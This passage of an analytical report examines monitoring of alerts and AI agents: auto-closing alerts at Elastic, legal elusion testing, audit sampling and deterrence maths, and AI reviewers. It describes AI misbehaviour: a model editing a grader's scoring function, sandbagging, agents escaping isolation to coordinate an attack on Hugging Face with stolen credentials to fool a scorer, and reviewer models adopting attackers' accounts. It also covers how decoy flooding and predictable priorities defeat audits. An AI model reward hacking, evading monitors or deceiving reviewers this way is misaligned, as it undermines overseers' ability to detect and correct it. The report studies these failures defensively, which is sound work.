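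2. An AI agent examines the alerts that remain. Before it starts, the software collects background from more than 20 sources, including other alerts about the same user or machine over the past 72 hours. The agent gives a verdict and rates its confidence as high or low. If it is highly confident that the alert is a false positive, the software attaches a note and closes the alert, usually within a minute.
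3. Every other alert becomes a case. Specialised agents investigate areas such as Mac laptops or cloud accounts, and the instructions for these agents forbid them to judge whether the activity is malicious. A final agent reads their findings and gives a verdict. If it is highly confident that the alert is false, the software closes both the case and the alert.

Elastic runs the queries first because they take little compute, are auditable, and give the same answer every time. A language model may invent facts, reason differently from one run to the next, or follow instructions an attacker has hidden in the data. Fixed queries also came first historically. An Elastic post describes an earlier system that checked alerts about the use of Amazon cloud keys against trusted sources, closed those that matched, and escalated the rest to a person. *Security Automation Evolved* (Ruijter, 2026) describes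 a similar history at the software company Sourcegraph, where a chatbot that looked up background for analysts came before rules that close alerts automatically.

Even a reliable query for a recent secure login shows only that an address is probably familiar, not that the activity behind the alert is harmless. An intruder working through an employee's compromised laptop would share the employee's address. The earlier system accepted a secure login from the past two hours, while the newer example accepts one from the past 24. The longer window clears more false alarms but also gives an intruder more time to benefit from someone else's login.

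Supporters can reply that the alternative is often no examination at all, so an alert that software has examined and closed may well have received more attention than one left open at the bottom of a queue for four years. Elastic's Nichols told SiliconANGLE (2026) that models are now efficient enough to go through every alert and give each a confidence score. According to Elastic, its specialised agents triaged an alert for $0.69, compared with $3.42 for a single general agent, in a test covering 36,822 conversations.

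Elastic also sells automatic closing to its customers, who attach a workflow to the detection rules they choose. An AI agent then classifies each alert as a true positive, a false positive or inconclusive. According to Elastic's documentation, *Alert analysis workflow*, the workflow closes an alert if the agent's confidence that it is a false positive falls within a set range, which starts at 0.85 by default. The note, the tags and the reason for closing stay on the alert.

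Elastic's documentation lists automatic closing as on by default, but its *Journey to AlertZero* describes it as optional and off until the customer enables it. A customer who relied on *Journey to AlertZero* but had the settings listed in the documentation could be closing alerts without having decided to.

A newer set of agents, released as a technical preview in November 2026, offers up to three levels of autonomy. *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that analysts must approve every proposed action at the "Manual" level. At the "Supervised" level, the agents can take selected actions and analysts review the results afterwards. When an analyst approves an action, the system records it as that analyst's decision. This makes a named person accountable, but a hurried click and a careful investigation can leave similar records.

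### What 92% agreement measures

*Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* (Musquez, 2026) reports that the AI's verdicts initially matched the reasons analysts gave for closing cases about 60% of the time. Analysts stopped reading its summaries because checking a wrong one took longer than investigating the case themselves. Agreement rose to 92% after the team gave the agents more context without changing the model. The team added the written investigation guide for each detection rule, personnel data such as whether the user was about to leave the company, and analysts' reasons for closing cases under the same rule in the previous 30 days.

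The improvement was clearly useful to the analysts, who began closing cases with a single click. But agreement with analysts is a poor substitute for knowing whether an alert was real, because the AI's and the analysts' judgements are not independent. The AI's verdict is already on the case when the analyst decides, and one button both closes the case and marks the AI as correct. The agents are also instructed to treat analysts' past decisions as the truth. If analysts have been wrongly dismissing one kind of attack, an agent that learns to dismiss it too will score higher.

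Agreement can also be high when a monitor is useless. Musquez gives the example of a rule that fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. Software that called all 50 alerts false would agree with the analysts 96% of the time and miss both real problems. The important number for automatic closing is the share of real problems that the AI calls harmless. An overall agreement rate combines those errors with harmless alerts that the AI calls suspicious. The 92% also can't cover alerts that software closed alone, because no analyst gave a reason for closing them.

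Even with that figure, Elastic's team let AI close only some cases on its own. Musquez's later post, *How Elastic's SOC decided to let AI close 12% of cases on its own*, breaks down the AI's accuracy at every confidence level and provides the query so that customers can repeat the analysis on their own cases. This breakdown is more useful than one overall figure because it lets a team automate closure only at the levels where the AI has done well. Software may close much more than 12% of all alerts, because alerts closed at either of the first two stages of the three-stage system never become cases.

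### Confident verdicts on unfamiliar attacks

A confidence score is most reliable for alerts similar to those it has been tested on, and new kinds of attack are the most likely to differ from them. If an unfamiliar attack triggers a rule that has produced 48 false positives in 50 alerts, the rule's history will push the agent towards dismissing the alert with high confidence. The rule-based screen in *Escalate or Close* failed in a similar way on recent login-bypass attacks. Raising the confidence threshold offers little protection, because the system gives these wrong dismissals high scores.

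Even for familiar alerts, a confidence score may not be a probability. If it is one, 0.85 confidence that an alert is false means a 15% chance that it is real. That is slightly higher than the base rate in the invented example's best group, where review is worth its cost once the harm exceeds $43. If the harm were $10,000, the formula would allow automatic closing only above a confidence of about 0.9994. So a team that closes alerts at 0.85 must believe either that the harm is tiny or that the AI is right much more often than its score suggests. The second belief may be correct, but the team can establish it only by comparing the scores with verdicts from reviewers who haven't seen them.

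Defenders of automatic closing have three main replies. The first is to keep a fixed list of actions, such as deleting backups, whose flags are never closed automatically. A team then doesn't need to estimate p for severe harms it can name in advance. The list doesn't help with a new attack that looks like routine activity and isn't on it.

Teams can also set a separate threshold for each detection rule. The formula supports this, because closing an alert about a stolen administrator password requires much more certainty than closing one about a spam message. Elastic advises customers to begin with a few well-understood rules, compare the AI's notes with their analysts' judgements, and enable automatic closing one rule at a time. If a rule has a long record, the team can check the score against it, though the record covers only the attacks that analysts have recognised.

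Closing an alert can also be reversible. If the system keeps its records, an analyst who discovers a new attack can reopen earlier alerts about it, which is especially useful against an intruder who stays in a network for weeks. But something else has to reveal the attack first. Elastic recommends that customers monitor "true-positive escapes" (real problems that the system wrongly closed) more closely than the reduction in the queue. Someone has to review at least some of the closed alerts to count the escapes that nothing else has revealed.

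## The case for closing most flags and auditing a random sample

Reviewing a random sample of the closed flags can supply that count with a fraction of the work of full review. Every closed flag then has a known chance of being reviewed. That chance is one in twenty if the team samples 5%, a rate OpenAI also uses for a random check in its own monitoring.

Auditing a random sample measures mistaken closures, and it may also deter people from hiding harmful actions among the kinds of flags that the system usually dismisses. A team that can wait for results to accumulate can measure its mistaken closures with a very small sample, but deterrence often needs a larger one.

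### How lawyers test a discarded pile

Lawyers in the United States already audit discarded items in this way. A company in a lawsuit has to hand over the documents the other side is entitled to, called responsive documents. Its files may run to millions of items, so it narrows them with search terms or with software that predicts which are responsive. The documents left behind are called the null set, and an elusion test estimates how many of them are responsive.

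The law firm Sidley describes one such test in a patent dispute over a fan worn around the neck. The company Deal Genius had to review a random sample of the null set, which in that case included both the documents that matched no search term and those its reviewers had read and rejected. According to the decision published by FindLaw, Deal Genius had to redo part of its search, which produced 54 documents, and then run the test to check that it had missed nothing relevant.

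The plaintiffs in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* wanted to randomly sample the null set, the documents that the search had discarded. The defendants opposed sampling and offered instead to discuss further searches if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that certain categories of documents were missing. Sampling has an advantage, because people who have never seen the discarded documents will struggle to say what is missing.

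A detailed protocol comes from Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, an order by a US magistrate judge. When a party has used predictive software and believes that its review is complete, it draws 3,000 documents at random from three piles:

| Pile of documents | Sample | Equivalent in layered monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Judged responsive | 500 | Flags that reviewers confirmed |
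| Read by a person and judged non-responsive | 500 | Flags that reviewers dismissed |
| Excluded by the software, never read | 2,000 | Flags that a later layer closed unseen |

The party mixes the samples and gives them to a lawyer who knows the case. The lawyer judges every document without knowing which pile it came from or what anyone decided about it before. This information is hidden because a reviewer who knows that a document comes from the discarded pile already has a reason to think it is unimportant.

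The party then scales up each result. If 20 of the 2,000 documents sampled from an unread pile of one million are responsive, the estimate is 20 × 1,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 10,000 missed documents. Doing the same for the other two piles lets the party estimate recall, the share of all responsive documents that the review found.

Gilbert treats recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as proof of one. The parties also have to consider whether the missed documents are new and important or mostly duplicates. If the rejected or unread piles still contain many documents that matter, the review continues and the party may have to repeat the test. A monitoring team also needs to check how serious its misses are, because missing ten spam messages lowers the catch rate as much as missing ten deleted backups.

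### Why the other piles need sampling too

Testing only the unread pile takes less work, but it can make a poor review look good. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of electronic evidence specialists, gives a hypothetical case with five million documents. Reviewers marked 250,000 as responsive and 750,000 as non-responsive, and the software excluded the other four million. A sample of 2,000 excluded documents contains 40 responsive ones, which implies 80,000 in the whole excluded pile. If the reviewers made no mistakes, recall is 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%.

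Samples from the other two piles lower the recall estimate. Of the 500 sampled documents marked responsive, only 450 are, which lowers the number found to 225,000. Of the 500 sampled documents that reviewers rejected, 200 are responsive, which adds 300,000 misses. Recall is then 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

Real reviews have shown gaps of this kind. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the law firm Redgrave ran two reviews of the same 45,004 documents in 2026. A generative AI tool found 88% of the responsive documents, while a team of 24 people working with older predictive software found 64%. Yet an elusion test on the older software's discarded pile had reported 100% recall. ACEDS explains that the missing documents weren't in that pile because people had read them and wrongly rejected them. ACEDS also cites a 2024 comparison in which elusion tests sometimes overstated recall by 16 to 36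 percentage points. The ACEDS author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but courts have reached similar conclusions. In a 2025 case about insulin prices, Express Scripts wanted to leave out documents that had gone through quality control. The judge was concerned that this would make the recall figures opaque and ordered the three-pile protocol instead, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025).

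A monitoring team that samples only the flags closed by software would have the same blind spot. It would learn how often layer two wrongly discounts a flag, but not how often a tired analyst dismisses a real one. Blind review of some of the flags closed by people would add little work, since people close only about 500 a day in the invented example.

Runs that no monitor flags are harder to audit. The example has 949,910 of these a day, and five are bad. Reviewing a 5% sample would take almost 4,000 hours a day and would find one bad run every four days on average. A team may still want to review a small sample to look for unknown kinds of failure, and U.S. Bank did something comparable when it tested transactions below its alert thresholds. But a small sample won't give a precise estimate of how many bad runs the monitors miss.

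### What a 5% sample shows

In the invented example, layer two closes 49,505 flags a day, ten of which are real problems. Reviewing a 5% sample, or 2,475 flags, takes 206 hours, a full day's work for about 26 people. The sample contains an average of 0.5 real problems a day, and on about 60% of days it contains none.

Finding no real problems in a day's sample is therefore weak evidence that layer two is working. Statisticians often use the "rule of three" for such cases. If the true share of real problems is p, the chance of finding none in a sample of n flags is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n, the highest share still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For 2,475 flags, the limit is about 0.12%, or 60 of the 49,505 flags in the pile. So the team can say only that the pile probably contained no more than about 60 real problems.

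The limit of 60 is 3 divided by the audit rate of 5%, so it would be the same for a pile ten times as large if the team still sampled 5% of the flags. To rule out, from a single clean day, that the pile held more than 15 real problems, the team would have to review about 20% of it.

Pooling the results of several days gives a more useful estimate. Over 20 days the system closes 990,100 flags, including 200 real ones, and the team reviews 49,500 of the closed flags, or about one in 20. It should find about ten real problems. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 200 missed problems, or ten a day. Chance could easily have produced a few more or fewer finds, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about five to 18 a day. Since layer two passes on 85 real problems a day, its catch rate is between 82% and 95%.

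That estimate is precise enough to show that layer two falls short of the 98% catch rate that SOCs usually demand of alert filters. Before the sample, a catch rate as low as 0.17% was consistent with the labels. But the estimate took more than 4,100 hours of work, and a smaller daily sample would only spread that work over more days. Ten full-time reviewers, reading 960 flags a day between them, would need about 52 days to find the same ten real problems. To halve the width of the interval, the team would need to find about four times as many.

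The sample size should therefore depend on what the team wants to know. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* makes this point about technology-assisted review (TAR) of legal documents. It calculates the size from the number of responsive documents already found, the number of documents left unread, the lowest acceptable recall and the share of responsive documents expected among those unread. Fixing the sample at 2,000 flags, or at 5%, without considering these numbers may give a result too imprecise to act on.

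Pooling also assumes that conditions stay about the same. If the company updates layer two on day ten, the 20-day average will describe neither version. A sudden large failure is easier to notice. If the update raised the number of real problems closed each day from ten to 100, the sample would contain about five of them a day instead of one every two days, and the team would probably notice within a day or two.

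The estimate will be too low if reviewers miss real problems. If they recognise 80% of the real problems they read, they will find eight in 20 days instead of ten, and the team will conclude that layer two misses eight a day. The team can correct for this by dividing by 0.8, but only if it knows the reviewers' recognition rate. One way to measure that rate is to add known real problems to the sample without telling the reviewers.

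### How few problems the sample catches

A 5% sample catches very few bad runs. Under the formula from the discussion of downgrading, 85 + 10 × q, a 5% review rate raises the number of bad runs that reach a person from 85 a day to 85.5, and the other 9.5 still go unseen. A team that presented its sample as a safety net would mislead people, because the sample measures how many bad runs go unseen but does little to reduce that number.

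Finding one missed problem can still lead the team to others, because they can use the recorded reasons to reopen flags that layer two closed on the same mistaken grounds. If one mistake accounts for half of the misses, finding one of them could lead the team to five real problems from the same day and perhaps hundreds from earlier months.

### Sampling some groups more heavily

The team can catch more problems without extra work by sampling some groups of flags at higher rates than others, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Suppose again that five of the ten real problems are among 500 flags on runs where the agent took instructions from a text file. The team reviews all 500, then uses its other 1,975 reviews on a random sample of the remaining 49,005 flags, about 4%.

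| Group | Flags per day | Reviewed | Real problems in the group | Expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions from a text file | 500 | 500 | 5 | 5 |
| All other discounted flags | 49,005 | 1,975 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Total | 49,505 | 2,475 | 10 | 5.2 |

The work still takes 206 hours, but the sample now contains 5.2 real problems a day instead of 0.5. The team has to change how it estimates the total number of real problems, though. If it treated the 2,475 flags as an ordinary random sample, it would multiply 5.2 by 20 and wrongly conclude that the pile held 104 real problems.

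The correct method weights each real problem found by the inverse of its chance of selection. A problem from the text-file group was certain to be selected, so it counts once. One from the other group had about a 1 in 25 chance, so it counts about 25 times. On average this gives 5 × 1 + 0.2 × 25 = 10, the true number. Gilbert uses the same principle when scaling each pile of documents by its own size and sample. In this example, the daily estimate also varies about a fifth less than it would with a uniform 5% sample.

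The weights work only if the system records each flag's chance of selection at the time of the draw. Every group must also have a chance above zero, which is the overlap condition again. A team that reviewed only the text-file group would find five real problems a day and learn nothing about the other five, so the general sample has to continue even when the team is confident it knows where the mistakes are.

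Large weights also make the estimate vary widely from day to day. On most days the general group yields no finds, but on about one day in five a single find adds 25 to the estimate. A manager who saw the total rise from five to 30 overnight might suspect a disaster, so the team should report an average over several weeks.

### The audit rate needed to deter an attacker

So far the sample has been a measuring tool, and it would work equally well if nobody else knew about it. Deterrence depends on people knowing. Suppose an employee is considering using a company's agent to copy customer records, in a way that layer two will probably dismiss as routine. If nobody notices, the employee gains G. If a reviewer catches the theft, the employee gains nothing and loses P, perhaps a job. The team reviews a share q of discounted flags, and reviewers recognise a share r of the real problems they read,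 so the chance of detection is q × r. The employee's expected gain is

(1 − q × r) × G − q × r × P

The attempt stops being worthwhile when this falls to zero or below, which happens when

q × r ≥ G / (G + P)

If the loss is nine times the gain, the chance of detection must be at least 1/10. If reviewers recognise 80% of real problems, the team has to audit 12.5% of discounted flags (0.10 ÷ 0.8). In the invented example, that is 6,188 flags a day, which would take about 65 full-time reviewers.

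| Loss if caught, compared with the gain | Detection chance needed | Audit rate needed | Flags to review per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times the gain | 1% | 1.25% | 619 |
| 24 times | 4% | 5% | 2,475 |
| 9 times | 10% | 12.5% | 6,188 |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 62.5% | 30,941 |
| One-ninth of the gain | 90% | None is high enough | – |

A 5% sample therefore deters only people who would lose at least 24 times what they hope to gain. In the last row, even reviewing every flag would not be enough, because reviewers miss a fifth of the real problems in the flags they check.

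The formula assumes that detection also takes away the gain. If the employee has already sold the records by the time a reviewer reads the flag, the condition becomes q × r ≥ G / P. If the loss is nine times the gain, the required audit rate rises from 12.5% to 13.9%. If the loss is smaller than the gain, no audit rate is enough, however good the reviewers are.

Other details favour the auditor. An attempt is less attractive if it takes the employee time or money. Many attacks also raise more than one flag. If an attack raised three, and the team drew and reviewed each one independently, an audit rate of 4.3% would give the same 10% chance of detection. Repeated attempts also make detection more likely. At a 4% chance of detection each time, someone who tries 50 times has about an 87% chance of being detected at least once.

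The audit rate can also vary between groups of flags, because an attacker would gain more from some actions than from others. Suppose that for 2% of discounted flags, an attacker would gain as much from the action as they would lose if detected, while for the rest the loss is 99 times the gain. Auditing the first group at 62.5% and the second at 1.25% takes 1,225 reviews a day, or about 102 hours. Auditing every flag at the higher rate would take about 25 times as much work. The savings depend on grouping flags correctly, and an attacker who can make a valuable theft look like a minor action will face the lower rate.

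### Research on audits with a fixed budget

Researchers have studied this problem as a game between a defender, who has too little time to check everything, and an attacker, who adapts to the defender's plan. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of a hospital that wants to stop employees from looking at patients' records without a good reason. The hospital can inspect only one of several targets, so it chooses a probability of inspecting each, as well as a punishment. The employee knows both choices, but not which target the hospital will inspect, and picks the most rewarding target.

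In this model, a hospital that threatens its staff with heavy fines may create a fearful workplace and lose productivity, so it can't simply audit rarely and punish harshly. Blocki and colleagues proved that a computer can efficiently find a plan as close as desired to the best combination of audits and punishment. Their paper is purely theoretical and doesn't measure what random audits gain over a fixed plan. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors, each of whom can inspect only certain targets. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies how to design audits for many different agents at once.

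Alerts are harder to model than a fixed list of targets, because neither side knows in advance how many false alarms will arrive. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*, Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2017) therefore let the defender rank types of alerts rather than individual ones. The defender picks an order at random, using probabilities it has chosen, and works through one type after another until the budget runs out. An attacker who knows the probabilities still can't be sure that a given type will come last.

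Laszka and colleagues tested the method on invented data and on access logs from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where five weekdays produced about 8.5 million accesses to patient records and 864,000 alerts. They limited the test to three departments and 12 patients to make an exact solution possible. Their faster method performed almost as well as the exact one. But they did not compare either method with a fixed order, so the results don't show how much the defender gained from being unpredictable.

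Yan, Li and colleagues made that comparison in *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018). They added a budget cap for each type of alert, so that one common type could not use up all the time, and let potential attackers decide not to attack. They used 28 workdays of Vanderbilt's records and a public set of 1,000 credit applications. The alternatives were a completely random order with well-chosen caps, random caps with the best order for them, and a fixed order that started with the violations most rewarding to an attacker.

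The fixed order tended to do very badly, because attackers could choose violations that the auditor would never reach. The optimised random policy did better than all three alternatives. In the hospital test, it deterred every simulated attacker and reduced the auditor's loss to zero with a budget that covered less than a quarter of the average number of alerts. A completely random order with the same kind of caps did substantially worse for most budgets, so the auditor has to choose the right probabilities as well as randomise.

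Those simulated attackers were easier to deter than real people might be. Yan and colleagues assumed that attackers know the audit policy, calculate perfectly and give up on an attack when they no longer expect to gain from it. The researchers also made up the gains and penalties, and acknowledge that they don't know how sensitive the results are to these values. The zero loss shows that a limited budget can be enough under favourable conditions, but a hospital that audited a quarter of its alerts would not necessarily stop all misuse.

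In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), Tong, Laszka and colleagues gave the attacker more information and more time. Their game runs over many periods, and the attacker sees which alerts are waiting, which ones the defender has investigated before, and the defender's policy. Only the defender's next choice is hidden. The researchers trained the attacker and the defender against each other using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error.

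Their first test used Suricata, an open-source program that detects network intrusions, on recorded traffic scaled up to resemble a larger network. About 92,000 false alerts arrived every half hour, and in one set of tests the defender could investigate 1,000. The learned policy did 50% better than dividing the budget evenly among alert types, which did significantly better than following Suricata's built-in priorities.

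The 50% figure measures how much a carefully chosen policy improves on a simple even split, and both cover every type of alert. The comparison between the even split and fixed priorities is better evidence about predictability, but Tong and colleagues give no single figure for that comparison. They also point out that fixed priorities, besides being predictable, ignore useful clues, such as an attack triggering an alert type that has few other alerts that day.

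In the second test, on credit card fraud, the learned policy typically did at least 25% better than the alternatives. The methods from the 2017 and 2018 papers sometimes did worse than an even split, because they plan for one period at a time while the attacker adapts over several. But the 2018 method beat the learned policy by 8% to 13% against a simpler attacker who just chose the most damaging attacks. So the best audit policy depends partly on how clever the attacker is, which a company rarely knows in advance.

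These experiments support a minimum audit rate for every type of flag, with higher rates where an attacker has more to gain. They give less support to a strict priority queue. If reviewers never reach the bottom of the queue, an attacker who learns this can avoid review by triggering only low-priority flags. In a SOC, an alert type that software always closes would be the most predictable target.

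### Problems that audits cannot deter

Frequent audits can deter deliberate misbehavior but not accidents. An agent that deletes backups because it misread an instruction will do so however often the team audits. If most of the ten daily misses are mistakes of this kind, raising the audit rate from 5% to 12.5% prevents few of them. Each day, the higher rate takes another 309 hours and finds less than one more real problem. The team should therefore find out what kinds of problems it is missing before it adopts an audit rate designed to deter.

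Some attackers also have little to lose. A stranger who plants instructions in a text file may be anonymous and can try again from another account. Their P is close to zero, so no audit rate is high enough to deter them. The same may be true of an employee who is about to leave, or of someone who wants to cause damage and doesn't care about the consequences.

It is unclear what P would mean for an AI agent. The company can stop a run, withdraw the agent's permissions or retrain the model, but the threat of these measures is useful only if it changes what the agent does. The company can't assume that it will just because audits deter employees. It can use the formula for people who misuse agents, and rely on limits to the agents' access for everything else.

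An attacker can also weaken the audit by flooding it with decoys, which are harmless actions that raise flags. If the team reviews 2,475 discounted flags a day and the attacker adds 49,505 decoys, the audit rate falls from 5% to 2.5%. If the team keeps the rate at 5%, it has to review twice as many flags, which lets the attacker control its workload. The published models mostly omit this problem. Yan and colleagues argue that an attacker would lose more than they gained by manipulating the number of alerts, which is plausible in a hospital where employees open records under their own names. That argument doesn't apply to someone who can start thousands of agent runs cheaply.

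Sampling each account separately limits the damage, because a flood of flags from one account then leaves the audit rate for the others unchanged. But it doesn't expose the attacker's own harmful action, which is still one flag among tens of thousands. A sudden rise in an account's discounted flags should therefore trigger an investigation, even if layer two classifies them all as harmless.

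## The case for giving the second look to an AI

People can read only a sample of the discounted flags, so an audit leaves most of them unread. But guaranteeing that every flag is reviewed does not require a human reviewer. An AI could review all 49,505 discounted flags in the invented example every day and pass only the worrying ones to people.

Elastic reported a cost of $0.69 per alert for its specialised agents. At that rate, AI review would cost about $34,000 a day, compared with about $248,000 for human reviewers. An AI can also review an alert within minutes, so if an agent publishes customer records, the company has a chance to take them down before many people have copied them.

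### OpenAI's monitoring in March and October 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI was using its strongest models to monitor its internal coding agents. GPT-5.4 Thinking read about 99.9% of the traffic, including what each agent had seen, what it had done and its written reasoning. More serious cases went to people within 30 minutes. Tarre reported roughly 1,000 moderate alerts over five months, or six or seven a day, which one person could read carefully. So human review was not overloaded, but almost everything depended on how the model judged the tens of millions of other sessions.

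OpenAI's published evidence for that judgement was that the monitor had flagged every case employees reported independently, and others they had not reported. This is a fairly easy test, since employees are most likely to notice obvious misbehaviour.

The system OpenAI described on 29 October 2026 runs activation probes before the model-based reviewer, the investigative agent, the automated investigation and the human response.

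The simplest kind of probe takes the monitored model's internal numbers, called activations, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Developers choose the weights by training the probe on labelled examples until bad runs tend to score high and good runs low. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score instead of doing the task as intended. Probes trained on that signal can detect the cheating as it happens. But a probe gives only a score, so a later layer has to determine what the agent did.

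OpenAI also sends the model-based reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag. In the invented example, this would add about 47,500 runs a day to the 50,090 that layer one flags, nearly doubling the reviewer's work to reach one more bad run every four days. The sample is more useful for measuring what the probes miss, provided that the later layers can identify bad runs. The first layer now determines much more than it did in March, when a language model read nearly every session. A session with a low probe score now has a one in 20 chance of reaching a language model.

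OpenAI tested the system on recorded incidents. The system rated 79.6% of them urgent, or 90.3% and 91.4% when two broader levels of concern are included. About 12% of the incidents fell between the urgent and broadest levels, so their flags were in effect downgraded. The other 8.6% fell below even the broadest level, which is more than four times the loss that SOCs usually tolerate from an alert filter. Somebody had already found all of these incidents, and those that nobody has noticed may well be harder to catch.

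The company also uses simulated attacks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the monitors) and audits of current internal traffic. Unlike recorded incidents, the audits can reveal kinds of failure that nobody has seen before.

OpenAI's post has no section on cases that a later layer clears. The random 5% does not include them, because it comes from traffic the probes did not flag. If a probe flags the deleted backups and the model-based reviewer then accepts the agent's explanation, an audit of current traffic might still pick up the case again, but only if the audit includes cleared cases.

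A company could answer much of this question by publishing the share of test attacks that its monitoring system escalates through every layer to a human reviewer. As of early 2026, Anthropic had published how often its monitors flagged constructed attack transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts the later filters passed on.

### What AI auditors catch

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides transcripts that outsiders can use to test AI reviewers. In October 2025, it had people label misbehaviour in agents' runs on its own benchmarks, then tested how well AI auditors found the same cases. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano and added three newer auditors: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

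At a 5% false alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides its abilities. In one case of reward hacking, which all the auditors caught, OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system for solving a programming problem. It found that it shared a code library with the grader and edited the scoring function so that every answer would pass. In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers told a model to sabotage its task, then edited those instructions out of its reasoning. An agent that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces.

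Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to classify the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have solved this, but kept METR's prompt so the results would be comparable. A monitoring team can also lose flags through refusals, because software that treats a missing verdict as a harmless one will close a flag that no reviewer has examined.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they could test do not look feasible where catching nearly every case is very important, because catching more real problems brings more false alarms. They consider the same auditors extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is.

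Suppose that, in the invented example, an AI reviewer reads every discounted flag, catches 80% of the real problems, and has a 5% false alarm rate. It would pass on eight of the ten real problems, along with 2,475 harmless flags.

| Second look at the discounted flags | Flags people read per day | Hours of human work | Real problems among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read all of them | 49,505 | 4,125 | 10 |
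| People read a random 5% | 2,475 | 206 | 0.5 |
| An AI reads all of them and people read what it flags | 2,483 | 207 | 8 |

For about the same human work as a 5% random sample, the AI shows people 16 times as many real problems. The AI and the people together would cost about $46,600 a day. If people recognise 80% of the real problems they see, they find 6.4 a day, so the arrangement is worth its cost if each problem would do at least about $7,300 of harm. Having people read every discounted flag is worth the cost only if each problem would do more than $31,000 of harm.

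But 207 hours is still a full day's work for 26 people, and more than four times what they spend on the flags that layer two passes on directly. Raising the catch rate further would quickly add to that work. If catching all ten problems meant accepting a 20% false alarm rate, people would have to read about 9,900 flags, which would take more than 100 people a full day.

The AI reviewer clears 47,022 of the discounted flags, including two real ones, and the company must again decide whether to close flags that no one has looked at. Only about 1 in 23,500 of these is real, so the case for a further look is much weaker than before. These figures assume that the AI does as well on discounted flags as on METR's transcripts, although a discounted flag has already misled at least one monitor.

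### Estimating how common a problem is

An auditor that makes mistakes can still give a good estimate of a base rate if the team knows how often it makes them. The correction is

estimated base rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose 10% of an agent's runs involve reward hacking, and the auditor catches 80% of them. The team believes the auditor's false alarm rate is 5%, but it is really 5.1%. The auditor flags 12.59% of runs, and the formula gives a base rate of 10.1%, which is close enough for almost any purpose.

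The same small error ruins the estimate for discounted flags. If ten of the 49,505 flags are real problems, the auditor flags about 5.12% of them, and the formula gives a base rate of 0.15%. The team would estimate 76 real problems instead of ten. If the true false alarm rate were 4.9%, the estimate would be negative.

Hall and Thompson's recommendation therefore suits behaviour that is fairly common, such as cheating on hard tests. For problems as rare as those in the invented pile, the team would need to know the false alarm rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. The team would do better to have people check what the AI flags, along with a separate random sample of what it clears.

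### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

An AI reviewer adds much less if it misjudges the same runs as the layer before it. The largest public test of AI reviewers on a real incident gives reason to worry about this.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages during a test of their hacking skills. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how to fool the test's scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation of the incident by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research. They had six days at OpenAI to go through about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

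Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made the change look innocent. The reviewing agent's account did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive.

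The investigators then asked another reviewing agent to check the case. It answered that the first reviewer may have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board". This was the unauthorised message board where the agents were planning the attack. The second review was less accurate than the first, apparently because both reviewers relied on the attackers' own account of the attack.

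Agents also made more ordinary mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice the missing data, and they expect that other errors remain. They think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the analysis, also had what might be called a conflict of interest. METR estimates that about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. The investigators found no specific case in which it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, said the team does not believe the model deceived them but cannot confirm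 this.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, takes the episode as a test that AI oversight failed. METR's investigators were more favourable, and thought that a similar inquiry without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. If nobody else will read a discounted flag, a reviewer with poor judgement may still be better than none. But the analysis used about $400,000 of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, examining every discounted flag in the invented example would cost about $15 million a day, so a company can afford to investigate only a few of them in that depth.

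Suppose that, in the invented example, layer two and the AI reviewer both discount six of the ten real problems because of the same misleading explanation in the transcript. The reviewer then recovers 80% of the other four, or 3.2 a day. People still have to read nearly 2,500 flags, so this shared mistake raises the time they spend per real problem found from 26 hours to about 65. That is still far less than the 412 hours under random sampling.

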